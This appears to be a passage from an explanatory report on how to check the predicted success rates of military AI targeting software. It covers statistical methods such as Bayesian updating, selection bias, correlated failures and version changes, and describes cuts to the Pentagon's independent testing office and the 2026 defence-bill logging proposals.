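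### Combining old tests with new combat results

An army usually has test results before it has combat results, and throwing them away would be wasteful. Bayesian updating combines the two. In its simplest form, an analyst starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, and then

estimated rate = (1 + w × test successes + combat successes) ÷ (2 + w × number of tests + number of combat engagements)

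The 1 and the 2 come from that starting assumption, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The weight w is how much one test should count compared with one combat engagement.

A weapon that hit in 18 of 20 tests a year ago has now hit in 6 of its first 10 combat engagements. The estimate depends heavily on w:

| Weight of each test | Tests count as | Estimated rate | 95% range |
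| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 78% | 63% to 90% |
| 0.25 | 4.5 of 5 | 68% | 44% to 87% |
| 0 | No tests | 58% | 31% to 83% |

With a threshold of 75%, an operator would fire if the tests counted in full and hold fire if they counted for a quarter.

One way to choose w is to halve it at regular intervals. With a half-life of six months, tests from a year ago have a weight of 0.25. The half-life can reflect how fast the enemy adapts. If the enemy has a 2.6% chance each week of fielding an effective countermeasure, the chance that it has fielded none falls to one half after six months. Against an enemy who adapts twice as fast, the half-life should be about three months.

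The combat results can show that the tests are out of date. If the true rate were still 90%, six or fewer hits in ten would happen only about 1.3% of the time. That is a good reason to investigate what has changed and to closely examine the bottom row of the table. But an analyst who chooses w after seeing the results can produce any estimate from 58% to 78%. It is safer to fix w beforehand and publish the estimates for other weights alongside the main one.

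### Outcomes nobody sees

A record of engagements includes only those that somebody approved. Suppose the software rates 200 proposed strikes at 90%, and a careful crew approves 100 of them, and 90 of those succeed. The software looks perfectly calibrated on this record, but if only 50 of the other 100 would have succeeded, the success rate across all 200 would have been 70%. The crew raised it to 90% by rejecting strikes that were more likely to fail. A commander would be seriously mistaken to read the record as proof that the crew was unnecessary.

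If the rejected strikes are treated as unknowns, the software's success rate over all 200 proposals lies between 45% (90 of 200, if every rejected strike would have failed) and 95% (190 of 200, if every one would have succeeded). That range is accurate but too wide to be very useful.

A better remedy for some predictions is to run the software silently, storing its recommendations while the staff work as usual without seeing them. Later reconnaissance may establish whether an object was a launcher, whatever anyone decided to do about it. If there isn't time to follow up every case, the army can check a random sample of those the crew rejected. Neither method can show whether an unfired missile would have hit, so predictions about hits must still be checked by firing missiles on a test range.

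### One cause, many failures

Five interceptors that fail because of the same faulty battery provide much less evidence than five unrelated failures. Three failures from one battery fault could also end the sequential test too early, because they would multiply the odds by 27.

Analysts can estimate how much information a group of related engagements contains:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

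In this formula, n is the number of engagements, m is the number in each raid, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same raid, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If r is 0.5, fifty engagements in ten raids of five provide only about as much information as 17 independent engagements.

Staff can partly correct for this by recovering failed weapons where possible, recording the cause of each failure, and counting raids as well as shots. They shouldn't delete the repeated failures, however, because if the battery fault is still in every interceptor, it will affect the next salvo too.

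### Software that keeps changing

After a model is updated, its old record may no longer apply. If a unit fires ten times a month and the developer releases a new version every month, the sequential test will rarely finish before the version changes.

Test cases with known answers can help the army judge how far the old version's combat record applies to the new one. The army keeps a set of cases that the developers have never seen and runs both versions on it. For example, the two versions might give different answers on 40 of 1,000 cases, with the new version right in 30 and the old one in 10. The new version's accuracy is then two percentage points higher, and if the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The army could then apply much of the old version's combat record to the new one, giving it less weight, as with old tests.

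Someone should still look at the ten new errors. If all ten are fuel trucks that the new version classifies as launchers, that version may be more dangerous to use even if it is more accurate overall. Someone should also regularly add cases from recent fighting to the stored set, because a new version could pass every old case and still fail on a decoy that first appeared last week.

### Secrecy

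The results an army uses to check its software could also help an enemy defeat that software. For example, an enemy who saw a table in which success falls from 90% to 40% under jamming would learn that jammers are worth buying.

The Pentagon's operational test office removed all public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said the office restricted the reports because adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. Critics in Congress replied that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, and that publication puts pressure on the Pentagon to fix dangerous faults.

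The official's concern is reasonable for new reports but much weaker for the old ones, because a foreign government that wanted them had years to download them.

Armies can keep the details secret and still let outsiders detect some kinds of tampering. Before a campaign starts, staff could number every prediction record and publish a cryptographic hash of each day's file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Adding some random text to the file prevents an enemy from recovering its contents from the hash. Months later, an inspector with security clearance could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had revised the predictions, and check the numbering for missing records. But outsiders would still depend on the inspector to judge whether the recorded outcomes were right.

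### Who does such checks now

In the United States, the main independent checker is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic trials of new weapons and was created because earlier testing lacked independence. In the 1970s, the officials responsible for joint tests reported to the Pentagon's chief weapons developer, and the services ran the tests themselves although they had an interest in the results. GAO reported in 1984 that Congress had just provided for a new test office answering directly to the Secretary of Defense.

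In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to this office. Its authorised civilian posts fell 76%, from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff numbers fell less steeply because many of those posts were already vacant. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 94 people before the order, including 12 from the military, and 46 in the new plan. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80%. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions.

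Its workload also shrank, but not as much. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. That works out to about two programmes for each of the 126 positions before the cuts and nearly four for each of the 45 afterwards.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that they particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. That shortage matters here because jamming ruined the Excalibur shell's success rate in Ukraine.

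Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The services also still have their own test teams. GAO identified a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach the troops, but it didn't identify any that had done so because of the cuts. The cuts also make missed faults harder to find, so the lack of a known case is only somewhat reassuring.

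Fast-track programmes receive the least independent scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 active projects in the "middle tier", a faster route for getting new equipment to the forces. Some of the office's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the repository of test records that DOT&E uses, and a halt in work on the contract disrupted access to the data for about two months. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. An army that wanted to compare predictions with outcomes over several years would need records that stay available after a contract ends.

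Units could do some of this work themselves. CSET recommends that they share performance figures with data scientists and appoint an officer to document AI failures and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. The Pentagon's central office for such work, the Responsible AI Division, had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share lessons between parts of the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

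### Checking the simulations

Many predicted success rates come from simulations, which need checks of their own. Under American law, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count as operational testing. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.102, from December 2024, sets procedures for validating the models that testers use and for accrediting them, which means officially accepting them for a stated purpose. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still reported a gap for Patriot.

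Rules can't help if people build models on unsuitable data. In 1977 the Pentagon staged mock air battles to learn how the number of aircraft on each side affects the outcome. The crews had no mission, such as defending an airbase, and could escape into a safe area whenever a fight went badly. GAO found that the Air Force and the Pentagon's test office used the results for simulations even though the testers had advised against using them to model large air battles. In a 1979 test of aircraft supporting ground troops, the estimates of effectiveness came from mathematical models whose assumptions nobody had verified.

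Analysts can check a simulation with the same procedure they use for engagements. They write down what the simulation predicts for a live test, run the test and compare the results. Hits and misses alone are a weak check, since 8 hits in 10 flights are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. Analysts learn more from quantities they can measure on every flight, such as when the radar first detected the target and how close the interceptor came to it. They should choose the quantities that are most in doubt.

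### Logging rules before Congress in 2026

Two versions of the American defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require more records of how military AI performs. The House version covers autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets or plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to such software a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon would have to set requirements for testing these systems, making them auditable and rapidly revalidating them, according to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The bill that the committee approved in June would also create a programme to report and track AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon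 Markup*.

The Senate committee's more specific version would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). DOT&E would have to ensure that the systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, but the same year's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

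By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill and the Senate committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, so neither version's AI provisions were law at that point.

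Target-selection records would have helped the investigators of the Minab strike, who had to reconstruct how an outdated entry became a recommended target. Engineers could use an incident repository to find faults, but not to tell whether predictions are accurate. Twelve reported failures could come from 100 recommendations or from 10,000, and the reports would leave out any failure nobody noticed. To check a predicted success rate, the Pentagon would also need to log every recommendation, including the successful and rejected ones, with its stated probability, and add the outcome once it is known.
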